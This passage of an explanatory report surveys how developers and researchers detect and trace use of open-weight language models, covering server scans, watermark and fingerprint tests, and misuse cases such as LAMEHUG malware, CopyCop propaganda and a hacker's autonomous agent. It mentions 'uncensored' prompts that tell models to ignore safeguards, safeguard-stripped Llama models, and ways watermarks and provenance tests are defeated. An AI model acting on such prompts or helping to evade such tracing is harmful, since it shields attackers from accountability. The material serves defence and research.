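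Telemetry is mainly useful to a developer for measuring how much people run models of a given design on their own or rented machines. The makers of the software hold the records, and the developer gets only what they choose to publish.

### Searching the internet for open servers

Security researchers can find some running models without the cooperation of users, hosts or software makers. Every computer reachable over the internet has an address, and programs on it listen for messages on numbered channels called ports. A scanner sends a short message to many addresses and ports and examines the replies. Ollama, a free program for running language models on one's own computer, replies in a recognisable way and lists the models it holds.

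Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it is installed on. Changing one setting makes it available to other machines. Some users may do this to reach their model from a phone or a second computer, without realising that they have opened it to everyone. A scan therefore finds users who changed the setting and added no effective protection. It misses those who kept the default setting or whose router or firewall blocks outside requests.

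In January 2026, SentinelLABS, the research group of the security firm SentinelOne, and Censys, a company that scans the internet, published *Silent Brothers*, a report on 293 days of scanning. It reports 7.23 million observations of 175,108 Ollama servers in 130 countries. About 30% of the servers were in China and just over 20% in the United States, according to SecurityWeek's *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse*.

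Most of these servers were not available for long. The table groups them by how often the scan found them, using the published percentages. The server counts and averages are approximate, and the middle row is what remains after subtracting the other two.

| How often the scan found the server | Servers | Share of servers | Share of observations | Average observations per server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
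| Once | 63,000 | 36% | Under 1% | 1 |
| 2 to 100 times | 89,000 | 51% | 23% | 19 |
| More than 100 times | 23,000 | 13% | 76% | 240 |

Any percentage from such a scan depends on whether it counts servers or observations. If every server in the bottom row ran a certain model and no other server did, that model would be present on 13% of servers but in 76% of observations. The share of servers is better for estimating how many people have tried a model, and the share of observations for estimating how much of the available capacity it uses.

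An earlier count, described in Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025), was much lower. In a single day in September 2025, Censys found Ollama on 21,100 servers. More than half were in one Amazon network, and over 70% of the machines there appeared to offer at least 49 services, far more than an ordinary server would. Censys concluded that many were honeypots, decoys that security researchers set up to attract and study attackers. It removed every machine with more than 45 services, which left about 10,600.

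SentinelLABS's total includes every server that was reachable at any time over 293 days, even for an hour, while Censys's count includes only those reachable on a single day. If SentinelLABS recorded each reachable server about once a day, its 7.23 million observations amount to about 24,700 servers a day, close to Censys's 21,100. SentinelLABS doesn't describe removing decoys, so its total may include many of them. It may also count some machines more than once, since internet providers often give home customers new IP addresses. About 10,000 is a better estimate than 175,000 for the number of real servers open to strangers on a given day in late 2025.

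### What an open server reveals about its use

A developer could use a scan to look for its own models. SentinelLABS found that Llama was the most common model family, followed by Qwen2 and Gemma 2, whether it counted servers, observations or days. These were mostly modest models that had been compressed to fit ordinary hardware. In OpenRouter's ranking, by contrast, Llama had dropped out of the top ten, which is further evidence that a broker's data can't stand in for data on self-hosted use.

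A scan can record which models a server holds and whether one is loaded and ready, but not how many requests it answers. Servers on home and telephone networks held more models on average than those of small cloud companies, but were less likely to have one running. About 5,000 servers were reachable 87% of the time and had an average of 1.8 models running. These servers are probably in regular use.

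Identifying a server's owner is harder. An IP address usually leads to a cloud company or an internet provider, which knows who its customer is but won't normally tell a researcher. For between 16% and 19% of the servers, depending on the method, SentinelLABS could not even determine what kind of network they were on. It notes that this also makes it difficult to warn the owners.

Some servers provide evidence of what their models are used for. Nearly half reported that their models could use tools, such as software for looking up files or running code. Ollama's replies sometimes also include the system prompt. SentinelLABS found at least 201 servers with standard "uncensored" prompts, which tell the model to ignore its safeguards.

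That is about one in 870 of all the servers in the study, but this figure is not the rate of uncensored use. SentinelLABS could read only the prompts that servers included in their replies, and it doesn't report how many servers did so. The rate among those servers would be about 1% if there were 20,000 of them, and about 10% if there were only 2,000. The search also looked for standard wording, so it could miss prompts that people had written themselves. It would also miss derivatives that no longer refuse requests, because their owners don't need a prompt to switch refusals off.

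Censys directly asked the models on its 10,600 servers what their purpose was and what their prompt said. Only about 1,500 servers returned an answer to either question. Most of the common answers were generic descriptions of an AI assistant, but one server returned a verse from the Gospel of John, and many others described a role in supporting mental health.

A model's answer about itself is weak evidence, however, because it can be plausible but false. One server's reply to Censys identified its model as ChatGPT, based on GPT-4, a closed model that nobody can download to run in Ollama. Another server returned a question about choosing a career as its prompt. System prompts that researchers read from a server's settings are more reliable because the model doesn't generate them.

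Even a genuine system prompt shows only what its writer intended the model to do, and someone else may be using the server. SentinelLABS warns that strangers can send requests to an open server, at the owner's expense, to produce spam or phishing messages. An investigator who traced such messages to a home computer might find that its owner had installed Ollama to help with homework and didn't know anyone else was using it.

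## Can a released model, or what it produces, be recognised later?

An investigator who can't trace a phishing message to a server may still be able to work out which model wrote it. This is easiest if the developer gave the model a watermark, a statistical pattern in its output that readers don't notice but a test can find. Other methods identify the model itself when someone uploads it under a new name or sells access to it. Some use fingerprints, which are planted or natural traits that distinguish a model and its derivatives from other models. Others use heritage inference, which means working out a model's parent from its weights or behaviour.

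### How a watermark test works

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software that runs the model picks one at random according to those probabilities. Many watermarks change how the software picks. *MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025) describes one such watermark, the "green list" method. Before each pick, the software uses a secret key and the preceding token to sort the vocabulary into green and red parts, then makes the green tokens somewhat more likely. Anyone with the key can repeat the sorting later and count the green tokens in a text.

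Text from a person or an unmarked model should contain about as many green tokens as chance predicts. The test measures how far a text exceeds that number:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens in the text, g is the number of green ones, and γ (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary that is green. An unmarked text would contain γT green tokens on average. The square root is the standard deviation, which is how much the green count typically varies between unmarked texts. The score z is therefore the number of standard deviations by which g exceeds γT.

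Suppose half the vocabulary is green and a text has 200 tokens, or about 150 English words. An unmarked text of this length would have 100 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. A text with 130 green tokens has a z-score of about 4.2. Roughly 11 in a million unmarked texts would score this high by chance.

A teacher who checks 30 essays would almost never see such a false alarm, but a social network that checks ten million posts a day would see about 110 daily. If the marked model had written only 100 of those posts, more than half of the flagged posts would be false alarms. Most studies of watermarks use much looser thresholds, at which 1% or 5% of unmarked texts set off false alarms, or 100,000 or 500,000 in ten million posts. A platform scanning every post would need a stricter threshold, so it would detect a smaller share of marked text than these studies report.

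The test also needs much more text when the mark is weak. If later changes to the model cut the green share from 65% to 55%, the excess over chance falls to a third, and it takes nine times as much text to reach the same score. A text of 1,800 tokens would then have 990 green ones, compared with 900 expected by chance, which again gives a z of about 4.2. Few emails or social media posts are that long. An investigator could combine several posts from one account, but would have to assume that the same model wrote them all.

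### Putting the mark in the weights

The developer of a closed model runs the software that picks the tokens, so it can watermark every answer. Users of an open-weight model run that software themselves, and ordinary programs for running models don't add the developer's watermark. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) therefore conclude in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* that a released model needs the watermark in its weights, so that it affects the token probabilities the model produces.

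A developer can do this by distillation, which means training one model to imitate another. The developer trains the model to imitate a copy of itself that runs with the green-list software switched on. The trained model then favours green tokens without the software, and the same z test detects this preference in its text.

Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari (2025), in *GaussMark*, avoid the extra training. They add a small random number to each weight in one layer of the model, and the list of these numbers is the secret key. To test a text, the developer goes back to the original, unmarked model and calculates how a small change to each of those weights would affect the probability of the text. If the marked model wrote the text, the changes that make it more probable should tend to match the random numbers in the key:

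ψ = ⟨ξ, ∇ log p(y)⟩ / (σ‖∇ log p(y)‖)

In this formula, ξ is the key, σ is the typical size of its numbers, and p(y) is the probability that the original model gives to the text y. ∇ log p(y) is a list of how strongly, and in which direction, each weight affects that probability. The angle brackets mean that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry and the results added up. The denominator scales the sum so that ψ behaves like z for any text unrelated to the key, which makes a ψ of 4.2 as rare by chance as a z of 4.2.

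This guarantee doesn't depend on the text's author or style, which matters when someone is accused of cheating. But it is an average over all the keys the developer could have drawn. A released model normally has only one key, so the developer should also check how often that key raises false alarms on human writing.

Block and colleagues tested GaussMark on three small models, using 1,000 openings of news articles as prompts. Longer texts were easier to detect. Microsoft's Phi3.5-Mini was the hardest to mark because it writes more predictably than the other two, and a watermark can't much influence the choice of the next word when only one is sensible. The marked models were about as capable as the originals. On school mathematics problems, for example, the marked version of Llama 3.1-8B got 61.1% right and the unmarked version 63.0%, while the other two models did slightly better with the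 mark.

MarkTune starts with the same random changes and then strengthens the mark by training. The training rewards the model for writing texts with a high ψ and penalises it for drifting from good human writing or from a stronger model's output. Zhao and colleagues compared the methods on 500 news passages of 200 tokens each, at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts. With Qwen3-4B, they detected 79% of the texts marked by GaussMark and 96% of those marked by MarkTune. Google's SynthID, which marks text as the software picks each token, reached 99%.

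After another program had lightly paraphrased the texts, Zhao and colleagues still detected 85% of those watermarked with MarkTune, compared with 58% for SynthID and 44% for GaussMark. Heavier paraphrasing cut the rates to 25%, 7% and 14% respectively. A watermark can therefore help catch people who use a model's output with little or no editing, but someone who wants to remove the mark has a good chance of succeeding.

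### What ordinary changes to the model do to the mark

People who download open-weight models often compress, merge or retrain them for reasons unrelated to the watermark. Gloaguen and colleagues measured how such changes affect watermarked versions of Llama 2-7B. After each change, they had the model generate 100 texts of 200 tokens and tested them for the watermark, using a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of unwatermarked texts. The table shows how many of the 100 texts they detected.

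| Change to the marked model | Distilled green list | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Compression to 4 bits per weight | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Setting half the weights to zero (pruning) | 98–100% | 91–97% |
| Merging in equal parts with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% |
| Merging with nine parts of the unmarked original | 4% | 10% |
| Retraining on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 55% | 66% |
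| Retraining on general web text, 500 steps | 35% | 48% |
| Retraining on general web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% |

With only 100 texts per test, percentages near the middle of the range could be off by about ten points either way. A rate of 4% is no better than chance, because 5% of unmarked texts are also flagged.

Compression and pruning do little harm to the mark because they are meant to preserve the model's behaviour, including the mark. Retraining changes that behaviour, though lighter retraining with LoRA adapters did less damage. After 2,500 steps of LoRA training on mathematics, Gloaguen and colleagues still detected both marks in more than 95% of tests on news text. When they tested the retrained models on mathematics, the mark was considerably weaker. If the Nairobi firm retrained a marked model on farming questions, the mark would probably fade fastest in its answers about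 farming, which are the texts the public would see.

The merging results are probably too pessimistic. Merging a marked model with its unmarked original requires access to the original, and a developer that adds the mark before release has no reason to publish it. People usually merge derivatives of the same released model, which should all carry the mark to some extent. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) introduces a watermark designed for this kind of merging and tests it on merges of several fine-tuned models, repeated merges and three merging methods. It recommends merging with the unmarked original as a quick worst-case test.

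Marks also survive retraining better when the model has been trained with them for longer. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, a small, older model. They trained one version with the mark from the start, on about nine billion tokens, and added the mark to another afterwards, using about 40 million. They then retrained both on mathematics for 2,500 steps. At a 1% false-alarm rate, they detected 91% of the first version's texts and 48% of the second's. After the same amount of retraining on web text, the figures were 57% and 47%. Training a large modern model this way would be expensive, and the researchers are unsure that it would bring the same benefit.

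MarkTune is newer than these tests. Zhao and colleagues report that it kept much of its strength through 1,500 steps of LoRA training on web text and remained detectable after compression, pruning and merging. LoRA training is a milder test than the full retraining that erased most of the older marks, so these results don't show that the problem is solved.

### Planted questions and answers

A watermark is useful when an investigator has only text, but one who can send questions to a suspect model or download its weights has other options.

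| Method | What the tester needs from the suspect model | What the original developer must have |
|---|---|---|
| Planted fingerprint | Answers to questions or, for some versions, its weights | Secret questions and answers, planted before release |
| Comparison of weights | Its weights | The original weights |
| Training-order test | The probabilities it gives to chosen passages, or a sample of its text | A record of the order of its training data |

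Only the planted fingerprint requires a developer to prepare the model before release. This matters because Casper and colleagues found no mention of watermarks, fingerprints or similar methods in the documentation of the most downloaded models of 2025.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, planted fingerprints by teaching a model to give a particular answer to a few secret questions. Each question was a jumble of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random tokens, followed by the word "FINGERPRINT", and the answer was always the Japanese word for hedgehog. The researchers used 60 training examples, ten of them secret questions and the rest ordinary, and marking a model with 13 billion weights took less than a minute on one chip. If a developer suspects that a company's chatbot is its own model under another name, it can send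 the chatbot the secret questions, because an unrelated model has practically no chance of giving the hedgehog answer.

The team added these fingerprints to eleven models. It then fine-tuned the models on various collections of instructions and conversations to imitate users who adapt a model without saying where it came from, which produced 51 derivatives. With the most durable version of the method, every derivative still gave the planted answer to all ten questions. This version works only if the tester has the suspect model's weights, because the tester must attach a small private component to the model before asking the questions. A simpler version requires only the model's answers, but with it most models gave the planted answer to only 32% to 44% of the questions.

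The researchers improved the simpler version by phrasing each question as a normal conversation with an assistant. They tried this on 12 derivatives of four models. Eleven still answered every question correctly, and the twelfth answered 75% of them. But four derivatives sometimes gave the secret answer to questions that only resembled the real ones. Two did so less than 1% of the time, and the other two about 20% and 36%. These mistaken responses make it easier for a user to discover the fingerprint by accident and train it away.

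Planted fingerprints also work only while they are secret. To prove its case in public, a developer has to reveal the question, and other people can then remove that fingerprint from their copies. The developer could limit this by revealing one question at a time. Because the fingerprints are secret, outsiders have to trust that the developer planted the answer before release and didn't search afterwards for an odd question that happens to produce it. Xu and colleagues suggest that this may require a trusted third party.

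Natural traits avoid some of these problems. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) studies fingerprinting on 19 models, including four Llama models and several sizes of Qwen3. Its control tasks range from explaining a concept to writing a story. Including closely related models makes the test demanding, because models from the same developer tend to have similar training data and behaviour.

A simple comparison of two models' answers is an unreliable way to tell whether one derives from the other. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found that models trained separately on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its own derivative.

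### Comparing the weights of two models

When a suspect model's weights are public, one check is to measure how far they differ from the original's. In Xu and colleagues' test of this on Llama 2-7B, no single cut-off could separate derivatives from unrelated models. Three unrelated models of the same design were at distances of 115, 121 and 145 from the original. Most of the derivatives were much closer, some at less than 3, but Llemma, a derivative trained extensively on mathematics, was at 189.

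*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a better measure, which relies on the order of the small calculating units in a model. Each layer contains thousands of these units, and their order depends on the random numbers with which training began. If two models were trained separately, there is no reason for the 500th unit of one to resemble the 500th unit of the other. But the units in a derivative normally keep the positions they had in the parent, even after long retraining.

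The test takes a layer from each model and pairs up their units so that the total similarity is as high as possible. It then checks whether the paired units are in the same order in both layers. If one model comes from the other, each unit mostly pairs with the unit in the same position, whereas the order is random if the models are unrelated. The result is a p-value, the probability that two unrelated models would match at least this well by chance.

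The test then combines the p-values from all the layers, so that weak evidence adds up. A p-value of 0.1 in one layer means little, because one unrelated pair in ten would have a p-value at least that low. But if all 32 layers of a model had a p-value of 0.1, the combined p-value would be less than two in a hundred million.

Zhu and colleagues applied the test to 21 public models with the Llama-7B design, which form 210 pairs. The test identified all 69 pairs in which one model was derived from the other or both shared an ancestor. For the related pairs shown in the main results, the p-values were too small for a computer to store normally, below 1 divided by a 308-digit number. This was true even for Llama 2 and Llemma, which are separated by 750 billion tokens of further training, more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2. Unrelated pairs had unremarkable p-values, such as 0.36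 and 0.88.

The same test linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Meta's Llama 2-70B. When Zhu and colleagues compared the two, the p-value was again too small to store. Two other models of the same size and design, Llama 3.1-70B and Palmyra-Fin-70B, had p-values of 0.57 and 0.54 when compared with Llama 2-70B. The test detected the link because Miqu's units were in the same order as Llama 2's. The researchers needed only the two sets of weights, with no planted mark and no help from either company.

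Someone who knows how this test works can deliberately disguise a derivative without making it less capable. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test that resists many such disguises and also works when the two models have different designs. The second test has no mathematical guarantee against false alarms, but its results on the 141 unrelated pairs were spread out as p-values should be, and its results on every related pair were close to zero. It still recognised a derivative of Llama 2 after the team replaced and retrained any one of its 32 main processing blocks.

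The second test can also show which parts of two models are related. It identified the layers of Llama 3.1-8B that Meta used to build the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. The team also found that StripedHyena-Nous-7B, a model with an unusual design, shares only some of its parts with Mistral-7B. If a company built a product from pieces of several open-weight models and named only one, this could help identify the others.

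The researchers checked whether the tests would mistake two similar models for models derived from one another. They trained two models of the same design on the same data, changing only the random starting numbers and the order of the examples, and the tests correctly treated the two as unrelated.

### Recognising a model from the order of its training data

Suspect models are often available only through a website or an API, so nobody outside the company can examine their weights. Kuditipudi and colleagues developed a test for this situation that doesn't require a planted fingerprint. It relies on the fact that models memorise examples from late in training slightly better than earlier ones. Developers usually shuffle training data at random, so the order is different in every training run and works as a natural fingerprint.

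The developer gives the suspect model many passages from the developer's training data and records the probability the model assigns to each one. If passages used later in the developer's training tend to get higher probabilities, the suspect very likely comes from the developer's model. An unrelated model may have been trained on the same passages, but its probabilities would not depend on the order in which this developer used them.

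The correlation is only between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. At a correlation of 0.1, it takes about 3,000 passages of 64 tokens each to get a p-value of one in a hundred million. At 0.01, it takes a hundred times as many passages, or about 20 million tokens in total. The developer can cut the number of passages about tenfold by comparing the suspect's probabilities with those of a model known to be unrelated, which corrects for some passages being easier for every model to predict.

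Kuditipudi and colleagues tried the test on 41 derivatives of Pythia and OLMo, two model families with published training data. The test gave p-values of one in a hundred million or lower for all but six. The three clearest failures were small models that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. The test also worked in simulations where the suspect model returned text without probabilities, as most chatbots do.

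The researchers also found an apparent mistake in the documentation of a popular model, EleutherAI's pythia-2.8b-deduped. According to its name and documentation, the model was trained on a version of a large text collection with duplicates removed. But its probabilities followed the order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰. Researchers often use this model to study how training works, so the error may have affected their results. The case is also a warning against relying on developers' labels alone to trace where models come from.

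The main obstacle is access to the training order. Most developers of open-weight models don't publish their training data, partly because of copyright claims and competition, so only they can run the test on derivatives of their models, and others would have to trust the result. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose the order of a harmless part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles, so that an independent party could check the result.

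Recognising a model from text alone, without a watermark, is harder. One of the two methods the team tried counts how many eight-token phrases the text shares with each batch of training data, and checks whether later batches have more matches. With text from an unmodified Pythia model, 1.3 million tokens gave a typical p-value of 0.025, and 19 million gave 0.0003. The method needs far more text than an email or a single account would provide. But the researchers suggest that a developer could use it to estimate what share of the text on a social media platform comes from its model, which would be a rare direct measure of how much people use the model.

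The other method needs much less text but much more computing. The developer repeats the last part of the model's training several times with the data in a different order, then checks whether the suspect text is more probable under the released model than under these near-copies. A test on OLMo 2-7B, using versions that its makers had already trained in this way, gave a typical p-value of 0.0014 from 640 tokens. That would be useful evidence about a text already under suspicion, but the same threshold would produce about 14,000 false alarms in a scan of ten million unrelated texts. In tests on very small models, the method also stopped working once the models were fine-tuned on about 1% as many documents as the original training included.

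### Searching a whole hub

Zhu and colleagues compared 210 pairs of models, but a hub with two million models has about two trillion pairs. If one comparison took a minute, a single machine would need almost four million years to compare them all.

Comparing each model with a list of likely ancestors is more practical. With 300 base models, two million uploads require 600 million comparisons, which would take 1,000 machines about 14 months at the same speed. A searcher could skip many of these by checking each model's settings file, which shows its design, because the simpler test applies only to models of the same design. When an uploader has named a parent on the hub, one comparison is enough to check the claim.

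Comparing 600 million pairs of unrelated models would also produce about six million false matches if the searcher accepted any p-value below 0.01. A threshold of one in a trillion would produce practically none, and it would still have detected the related pairs in the main results, whose p-values were far smaller. A search like this could find many of the undeclared links missing from Laufer and colleagues' family trees, but not the private derivatives.

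### What a match proves

Matching weights show that two models are related, but not which came first. Two models derived from the same parent also match each other. Showing who copied whom also requires evidence such as release dates or training records.

A model can also learn from another without inheriting its weights. If a company trains a new model from scratch to imitate an open-weight model's answers, Zhu and colleagues' tests classify the two as unrelated. A watermark may reveal the connection. Zhao and colleagues found that a model trained to imitate one watermarked with MarkTune picked up most of the watermark. But this makes the watermark weaker evidence of a text's source, which may be the released model, one of its derivatives, or a different model trained to imitate it.

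None of these methods identifies the user. Everyone who downloads a model from a hub gets the same weights and the same mark. Gloaguen and colleagues point out that anyone can make a released model produce harmful text that carries the developer's watermark. A developer could in principle give each registered recipient a copy with a different key. Zhao and colleagues found that text marked with one key rarely triggers the test for another, so a match would point to a particular copy. But the developer would know only who first received that copy, and that person may have passed it on.

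Recognising a model's output doesn't reveal who used the model or why. If a developer found its watermark in a batch of phishing emails, it could conclude that the model, or one closely connected with it, had probably written them. The purpose would be clear from the content of the emails, but investigators would still need records from the email provider or from whoever ran the model to find out who sent them.

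## What have publications and investigations revealed about actual use?

In their papers, researchers name the open-weight models they used and give their employers and methods. People who use models for crime or espionage don't publish, so most of what is known about them comes from victims, security firms and the users' own mistakes.

### What researchers report about their own work

In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) looked for papers describing work that required a model's weights and could not have been done through a closed model's API. All three work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

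The researchers started with eight model families: GPT-2, Llama 2, Llama 3, Falcon, Mistral, Phi-3 and two generations of Qwen. For each family, they searched a database of over 260 million scholarly articles for papers with its name in the title or abstract. Among papers with at least two citations, they examined the 100 most cited, or all of them if there were fewer. They excluded papers that only mentioned a model. They also excluded papers based only on prompting, which means sending a model questions and studying its answers, because anyone can do that with a closed model too. They counted a paper only if they found a passage showing how its authors had used the weights.

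Of the 557 papers they reviewed, 258 passed this test (242 after removing duplicates). A developer that counted every paper naming its model would have overestimated this kind of use by about a factor of two. The table shows what the researchers did with the weights. The percentages add up to more than 100 because many papers fall into more than one category.

| Use | Share of papers | Example |
|---|---|---|
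| Fine-tuning | 67% | A team at Ohio State University trained models on chemistry tasks |
| Examining a model's internal workings | 27% | Researchers from Singapore located layers that are critical to a model's safety |
| Compression | 27% | A team shrank a version of Llama 3 to run on a laptop and a phone |
| Other modifications | 16% | Meta's researchers changed Llama 2 so that it could handle longer texts |
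| Further training on a large, general collection of text | 8% | Researchers improved GPT-2's Spanish |
| Combining models | 8% | Merging two models, or connecting a text model to an image model |
| Testing hardware | 1% | Running the same model on different chips |

These categories describe techniques, not purposes. Fine-tuning a model to help doctors and fine-tuning one to help an army would both fall into the same category. A developer could learn the purposes by reading the papers, but the published percentages don't show them.

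For comparison, the team reviewed 137 papers that used closed models. In 129 of them, the researchers had only prompted the model. In the other eight, which the team found through a separate search, they had fine-tuned one through OpenAI's API, which gives researchers little control over the training and no access to the model's internals. During the project, OpenAI also halved the amount of training data it accepted. Miller and colleagues conclude that open weights make possible research that closed models don't, and their examples support this. But the study can't show how common such research is compared with simply prompting open-weight models, because the team deliberately excluded papers that did only that.

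The papers also show who the users are, which download counts don't. Universities and other educational organisations contributed to 87% of the papers and companies to 50%. American organisations contributed to 65% and Chinese ones to 38%, including 12% to which both contributed. The next countries were the United Kingdom and Canada with 6% each, Singapore with 5% and Switzerland with 4%. These figures give little support to the claim that open weights mainly help researchers in poorer countries. They are weak evidence against it, however, because a sample of highly cited papers, most of them in English, will contain few by researchers at less prominent institutions.

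Download counts were a poor guide to research use. In the study's ranking of language models by Hugging Face downloads in 2024, Falcon came tenth and Llama 2 came 75th. But only 12 of the 100 Falcon papers required the weights, compared with 58 of the 100 Llama 2 papers.

The study's 258 papers are only a sample. GPT-2 alone had 1,163 papers with at least two citations, and the team reviewed 100 of them. The search also missed papers that used a model without naming it in the title or abstract. Miller and colleagues caution that they can't draw conclusions about companies and government agencies that don't publish research. The results are also old for this field, because papers take time to write and attract citations. The newest models in the study date from April 2024, so it doesn't cover DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 or gpt-oss.

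Even so, any developer could run a similar search for its own model without anyone's permission. It would find named users and descriptions of what they did, and could write to those users if the model turned out to have a fault.

### Malware that contacted a hosted model

On 10 July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, received reports of suspicious emails to government bodies, according to The Hacker News (2025). The emails came from hijacked accounts, appeared to be from ministry officials and carried malware called LAMEHUG. On a victim's computer, the malware used an open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, to write commands for collecting information and documents. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods, also records that LAMEHUG reached the model through Hugging Face's hosted service.

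Investigators could identify the model without a watermark or fingerprint. Malware that uses a hosted model normally has to specify the model and the address for its requests, and anyone who takes the program apart can find both. CERT-UA's *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software* (2025) appeared on 17 July, a week after the first reports and about eight months after Alibaba released the model.

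Alibaba could not have discovered this by itself, because the requests didn't pass through its computers. Hugging Face had a better chance of noticing. No single request would have revealed its purpose, but a burst of identical requests from several government networks might have stood out to someone looking for it. The purpose became clear only from the emails and the malware.

Identifying the attackers was harder. They sent their emails from a hijacked account and controlled the malware through other people's hacked computers, so those traces led first to more victims. CERT-UA's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* links the attack with "moderate confidence" to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russia's special services.

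TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) describes more recent malware, called CLOSEDQUORUM, that consults DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google's closed model Gemini before it chooses its next action. It is designed to keep working if it loses access to one of the services. If different companies run the four models, each receives only some of the requests, and a ban by one doesn't stop the attack. The malware is also hard to classify in a count of misuse by model type, because it uses both open-weight and closed models.

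### A propaganda network that ran its own models

CopyCop is a Russian influence network that publishes articles on websites made to look like news outlets. At one stage it published more than 19,000 articles a month, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets*.

The security company Recorded Future linked the sites to each other and to Russia without records from a model developer. The sites used Russian servers and had overlapping security certificates, which are files that websites use to prove their identity. Known Russian influence organisations also spread the sites' articles. The Alliance for Securing Democracy reports that Recorded Future judged the network "likely aligned with the Russian government" on this evidence.

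In September 2025, Recorded Future (2025) reported that CopyCop had begun to generate articles with models it ran itself. The company identified two versions of Meta's Llama-3-8B with their safeguards removed and considered it likely that the network was using them. Meta had released Llama 3 in April 2024, so any such use went unreported for at most 17 months. The delay may have been much shorter, because CopyCop could have started using the models long after their release.

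Meta had almost no chance of detecting CopyCop's use of Llama through usage data. Once compressed, the model needs only about four gigabytes of memory, so it fits on many home computers, and CopyCop did not need a hosting provider to run it. Meta could have read CopyCop's public websites, but it would still have needed evidence that Llama had generated the articles.

Token totals wouldn't have revealed the network either, even if Meta had been able to collect them. If each article took 1,000 tokens to write, 19,000 articles a month would take 19 million tokens. At the rate recorded in November 2026, OpenRouter's customers used that many in about a twentieth of a second. A propaganda campaign can affect a country's politics while using too little computing to be noticed in usage statistics.

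### Hackers who exposed their own files

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found one hacker because his AI agent accidentally exposed his files online. The hacker had connected DeepSeek to Hermes Agent, a program that lets a model use a computer, and sent it instructions through the messaging app Telegram. In response to one instruction, the agent started a file server in his main folder, which made the folder's contents available on the internet, including passwords for AI services, lists of targets and logs of what the agent had done. According to IT Brew, Andy Piazza, a research director at Unit 42, said his team could read the instructions the hacker was giving the models.

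The logs gave Unit 42 much better evidence of purpose than a download record or a scan could. They included a session from 7 May 2026 in which the agent looked for vulnerable computers and tried to break into them. Without the logs, the case would have been less clear, because the hacker described himself as a security researcher and ran a public project that used DeepSeek to sort reports of newly discovered software flaws, as defenders also do.

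The logs also show that none of the agent's attacks succeeded. The hacker tried to attack more than 460 targets, partly with the agent and partly by hand. He stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems, all by hand. Recording the whole campaign as harm caused by an open-weight model would therefore be misleading.

The hacker sent his requests directly to DeepSeek's own API, so the company could have detected this use by itself and banned him, just as the developer of a closed model could. Unit 42 published its findings on 30 July, 12 weeks after the session, and doesn't report any action by DeepSeek. OpenAI's systems refused requests that broke its rules, and the company had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign before Unit 42 shared any information. Although DeepSeek's model is open-weight, the availability of its weights made no difference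 to the main attack, because the hacker could have sent the same requests if DeepSeek had never published them.

The Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 obtained scripts and logs that show several state-linked hacking groups in China using DeepSeek, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. One group used it to write code for exploiting software flaws, and another to map a company's internet domains. The researchers said they couldn't always identify the model a group used. In an attack on a Taiwanese company's email system, they could tell only that the model was Chinese and probably DeepSeek.

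TeamT5 also reported that state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI. AI may have contributed, but the groups could also have grown or received new orders, and TeamT5 can count only the attacks it learns about. The firm had recorded no incidents involving Kimi K3, a more powerful Chinese open-weight model, and suspected that the model costs too much for hackers to run. This fits Tse and colleagues' prediction that mostly well-resourced groups will misuse the largest open-weight models.

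### A decoy that received an attacker's instructions

Security researchers also set up decoys, called honeypots, to observe how attackers use AI models. In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec ran one that looked like an unprotected model, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026). Attackers search for unprotected models so that they can use them without paying or identifying themselves. One group took the decoy for a working model and told it to find and break into other computers, steal data and install cryptocurrency-mining software, all without asking a person for approval.

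This method can reveal, before any victim complains, what someone wants a model to do. It also partly makes up for a limit of internet scans, which can find an open server but can't read the requests strangers send to it. But the decoy didn't carry out the instructions, so Symantec couldn't learn from it whether the same attack had succeeded elsewhere. The sender's address also revealed little, because a related request came from a different address the next day.

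The honeypot recorded more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most were attempts to find out which models were available, use stolen passwords for AI services, or locate exposed settings files. The total therefore measures how intensively people search for unprotected models, not how many attacks they carry out with them.

Attackers can conceal their identity on closed models too, by stealing a customer's access. The developer then receives the attackers' requests, but from the victim's account.

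### Why known cases can't show which models people misuse more

CBS News reported in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that Anthropic had discovered people using its closed model Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". The article attributes the discovery partly to Claude running on a system Anthropic oversees. Anthropic banned and reported the accounts. If the same people had put the same questions to an open-weight model on their own computers, no company would have had records to examine. A list of known cases would therefore include the Claude users but omit people who did the same thing with an open-weight model.

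The effect can be written as a simple equation. If N is the number of times people misuse a type of model, d is the chance that someone detects a case and p is the chance that a detected case is published, then the expected number of published cases is:

R = N × d × p

To compare actual misuse of open-weight and closed models, a researcher would have to correct the published numbers for the difference in visibility:

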